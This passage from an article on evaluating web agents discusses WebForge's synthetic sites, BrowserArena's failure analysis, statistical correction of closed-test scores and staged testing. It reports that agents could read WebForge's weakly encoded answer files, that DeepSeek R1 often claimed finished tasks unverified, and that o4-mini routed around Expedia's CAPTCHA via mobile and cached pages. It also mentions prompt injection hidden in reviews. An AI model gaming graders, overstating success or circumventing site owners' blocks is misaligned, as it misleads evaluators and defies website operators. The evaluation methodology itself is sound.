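The sites also help evaluators diagnose errors. If the agent books the wrong date or menu, the site returns a genuine-looking confirmation code that is different for each mistake, so the evaluator can tell what went wrong without reading the whole run.

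Yuan and colleagues claim that this resolves the trilemma between realism, reproducibility and scale. Their case is good on scale, since nobody had to write or check the tasks by hand, and fairly good on reproducibility, because each site is a set of files that anyone can open. But the pop-up on the wedding site appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so it may cover a button in one run and appear too late to matter in the next. An evaluator could fix this by using the same delays for every agent.

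The protection against cheating seems weak. Yuan and colleagues say they encrypt the answers, but their example uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as text that anyone can reverse without a key. The file in the example labels the correct code "ground_truth". An agent whose harness lets it open the site's files could read the answer without making a booking.

The claim about realism has the least support. Yuan and colleagues took reasonable steps to make the sites realistic, but they didn't measure whether scores on them predict scores on real ones, and they say that a formal study of this was beyond the scope of their work. Their main evidence is that three leading models came in the same order on WebForge as on a separate benchmark by the company Browser Use. Three models can come in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree with probability

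$$\frac{1}{3!} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

The third model was GPT-5.2 on WebForge but GPT-5 on the other benchmark. Two tests may also rank models similarly because some models are better at most things, even if neither test resembles ordinary use.

Validation can also make the sites less realistic. The wedding site originally reported form errors in the browser's own alert boxes. The refining agent replaced these with text on the page because many agents' software can't dismiss an alert box. This makes the task fairer, but real sites may use alert boxes, and an agent that can't close them will fail there. Similarly, the 326 discarded tasks probably include some that were broken and others that were only awkward for agents, as many real sites are.

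The sites also have no server behind them, so no other couple can book 16 May first. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Besides running paired tests on generated and real sites, researchers could remove the pop-ups and cookie banners and measure how much agents' scores change. Yuan and colleagues tested how each stage affects the share of tasks that pass validation, but not how the added distractions affect agents. Until someone runs these tests, WebForge is good evidence that AI agents can build plausible, repeatable sites cheaply, but not that agents that succeed on those sites will also succeed on real ones.

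Other researchers have made only part of the environment realistic. TimeWarp copies designs from different periods of the web, and Google's Mirror Dimension serves imitation sites at real addresses. It is easier to check whether one such feature matches its original than whether a whole website is "realistic".

### Finding failures live and then isolating them

Designers of closed tests have to decide which problems to include. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) draws on users' experience on live sites to make this choice.

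The researchers paid people to submit tasks that require using websites, such as finding the last train from Cardiff to Barry Docks that day. Two randomly chosen models attempted each task with the same harness. The person who submitted the task then watched recordings of both attempts, marked each step as correct or explained what was wrong with it, and voted for the better agent. After outages and other problems, the researchers had 109 usable responses from 98 people.

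Each of the ten possible pairs of models was compared only about 11 times, which is too few to rank the five models reliably. The comments on individual steps were more useful. Software grouped similar comments, and the researchers chose three recurring problems to investigate: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and agents that went straight to a web address from memory instead of searching for a suitable page. They then built a larger set of tasks for each problem.

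For pop-up banners, they generated 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed their agents a privacy banner. OpenAI's o4-mini judged all the runs, including its own:

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, if noticed | Declared the task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.8% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
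| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | Not applicable | 53.8% |

Most of the models noticed the banner but seldom managed to close it. This finding is more informative than a low success rate because it suggests that a developer should improve how the agent operates the banner's buttons rather than how it reads the page.

The result for DeepSeek R1 is harder to interpret. Anupam and colleagues say that R1 misleads users because it often reported finishing tasks without dealing with the banner. But R1 was the only model that couldn't see screenshots. It worked from a list of the page's elements, which may have included the headlines behind the banner, so it may not have needed to close the banner. The judge recorded only whether the agent reported finishing, and nobody checked the answers. R1 also had the highest rating in the users' votes, which could mean that it was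 often right or that users liked agents that claimed success.

Anupam and colleagues tested how the models respond to CAPTCHAs using 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked their agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to another website in 60% of the tasks, while o4-mini did so in 5%. o4-mini usually tried other ways to reach Expedia, including the site's mobile version (59%) and Google's stored copies (45%). The researchers treat this persistence as a strength, but a website owner who had put up the CAPTCHA to keep agents out might see it as a safety problem.

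The third set mostly failed to reproduce the problem it targeted. The researchers asked each model 100 trivia questions to see whether it would go straight to a website. In 500 runs, an agent went directly to Wikipedia once and answered without searching nine times. The original problem may have depended on the kinds of tasks users submitted, which trivia questions don't resemble. A developer who had relied on the trivia questions would have concluded that the problem hardly existed.

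These tests only partly isolate the failures. The banner and CAPTCHA tasks run on live sites, so the BBC or Expedia can change the test at any time. Anupam and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may depend on their set-up, and that a different internet connection might avoid some CAPTCHAs. They also didn't run the same tasks without the banner, so we can't tell how many the agents would otherwise have completed.

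Evaluators can then rebuild the failure on a site they control and run each task with and without it, as WAREX does. This takes continual work because any new agent or change to the web may bring new failures. It also works poorly for rare but serious failures, which a sample of 109 tasks would usually miss.

### Correcting closed results with a few real runs

Evaluators can also combine closed and live runs in a single estimate. Suppose an evaluator has run an agent on 1,000 booking tasks on copies of clinics' sites, but can make only 50 bookings on live sites. The closed runs may be biased, unlike the much smaller set of live runs.

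A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses live runs to correct the results of closed ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The evaluator runs each real trial in simulation too, with the same objects in the same positions. The average difference between the paired results estimates the simulation's bias.

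Let $f$ be 1 if the agent succeeds at a task in the closed test and 0 if it fails, and let $Y$ be the same for the live test. With $N$ closed runs and $n$ further tasks that the agent attempts in both settings, the estimate of its real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average closed score, and the second is the correction. If the evaluator picks the tasks for both sets at random from the same population, a poor copy makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

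The precision depends on the discordant pairs, the tasks at which the agent succeeds in one setting and fails in the other. If it succeeds at $b$ tasks only on the copy and at $c$ tasks only on the live site, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar f(1-\bar f)}{N} + \frac{1}{n^2}\left(b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\right)}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score in the $N$ closed runs. The second part is the square of the paired standard error for comparing two agents, except that the evaluator is now comparing two settings.

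Suppose the agent succeeds in 25 of the 50 live bookings. The table compares two invented copies:

| | Poor copy | Good copy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in 1,000 closed runs | 74% | 60% |
| Pairs in which only the closed run succeeded | 13 | 5 |
| Pairs in which only the live run succeeded | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | −22 points | −8 points |
| Corrected estimate | 52% | 52% |
| Standard error | 7.2 points | 5.0 points |

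For the poor copy, the calculation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{1000} + \frac{1}{50^2}\left(15 - \frac{11^2}{50}\right)} \approx 0.072$$

The 50 live bookings alone would give an estimate of 50% with a standard error of 7.1 points, so the 1,000 runs on the poor copy added no precision. With the good copy, the result is about as precise as one from 100 live bookings, so the closed runs saved the evaluator about 50 live bookings.

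More closed runs would hardly help in either case. Increasing the runs on the good copy from 1,000 to 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.8 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. An evaluator with money left over would gain more by spending it on more pairs or a better copy.

Results on the copy have to predict which tasks the agent will fail at live. A copy that ranks ten agents perfectly could still be useless for this purpose if each agent failed at different tasks on the copy than on the live sites. When live and closed results vary about equally, the method helps only if their correlation across tasks is above roughly 0.5. That correlation is about 0.45 for the poor copy and 0.77 for the good one.

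An evaluator can also make use of a poor copy by giving its results less weight. If she multiplies every closed result in the formula by one half, the standard error with the poor copy falls to about 6.4 points. She should choose the weight before she sees the results, or account for the choice when she calculates the standard error.

Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, on two robot policies. They report that it reduced the number of real trials needed for similarly precise results by 20–25%, so about 40 real trials with simulation were as informative as 50 without it. This reduction is much smaller than the good copy's in the invented example, even though they used advanced simulators. They also used stricter confidence intervals that hold for small samples, while the formula above is an approximation.

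Some newer systems predict a robot's success from generated video. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, similarly says that researchers have to check both the video and the model that grades it against paired real outcomes, because either can be wrong. Although the method is meant to avoid real trials, one study the survey describes needed more than 1,600 of them to check predictions for eight versions of a policy. Researchers can reuse the results if the predictions hold up for later policies.

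For web agents, random selection may be the hardest condition to meet. Evaluators tend to choose live tasks that are easy to stop or undo, as ClawBench did. If live sites cause more trouble in the tasks they avoid, the correction will be too small, and the narrow confidence interval will make the wrong estimate look reliable.

The correction also applies to only one agent at one point in time. If the developer releases a new model or the clinics redesign their sites, the evaluator needs new pairs. The method also helps little with rare harms, because 50 live bookings would usually miss them. Runs on a copy can't make up for this unless the evaluator already knows that the agent behaves the same way on the copy as on the live sites.

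### Testing in stages

Official programmes combine controlled and realistic settings by using them for different purposes. ARIA, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and field testing. For a booking agent, evaluators might first check whether it can fill in the form on a copy of a clinic's website. Red teamers might then hide instructions in the clinic's reviews or pretend to be its receptionist. In the field test, people would use the agent to book appointments they wanted.

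This order limits harm, because evaluators can stop before the field test if the agent does badly. But the stages measure different things, so evaluators shouldn't average their results. An agent that fills in 95% of forms and obeys 20% of hidden instructions doesn't have a meaningful overall score. Evaluators also need to use what they learn in later stages to revise earlier ones. If patients in the field test often change their minds halfway through a booking, evaluators should add this to the first stage and test the agent again.

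The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for the validity and reproducibility of evaluations. Paired runs can provide evidence on both, because other teams can repeat the closed half exactly and the live half shows how far the closed half's results apply.

### What a report should state

Besides the candidate and the conditions of the test, Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to state which other published results are comparable with theirs. This applies to every test, but it doesn't cover everything a reader needs to know about the environment, the grading and the risks. Those details depend on the setting:

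| What to state | Closed test | Open test |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The version of the copy and the features it leaves out | The sites, dates, country and type of browser |
| Tasks left out | Tasks that failed validation or that the script couldn't grade | Tasks that had expired, were blocked or were unsafe |
| Sampling | How the tasks and wording compare with those of real users | The same, and whether anyone chose the sites for convenience |
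| Grading | How often the grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails a run | The same, and how soon after the run the grading took place |
| Outsiders | How the evaluator checked that the agent couldn't reach the internet | What the agent sent to real sites and people, and who had agreed to it |
| Link to real use | The results of any paired live runs | The number of attempts and the uncertainty of the result |

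Both kinds of report should also include the number of attempts per task, the agent's time and money limits, and any human help. Kapoor and colleagues' advice to publish the logs matters even more for long case studies, because readers have no average to rely on.

A report on a booking agent could fit most of this into a paragraph. For example, the evaluator might write that a complete agent, with named versions of its model and harness, tried once to book an appointment at each of 50 real clinics in Britain between 3 and 5 March. She chose the clinics at random from those that take online bookings, and each had agreed to the test and cancelled the appointment afterwards. Two people checked every booking against the clinic's calendar. The agent booked the right appointment at 31 clinics, a success rate of 62% with a 95% interval of about 49% to 75%. CAPTCHAs caused six of the 19 failures.

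With this description, another team could repeat the procedure and check whether its result fell within the expected range. Someone who wanted to use the agent in Germany would know the test had not covered German clinics, and a clinic worried about wrong bookings would know to ask what happened in the other 13 failures.
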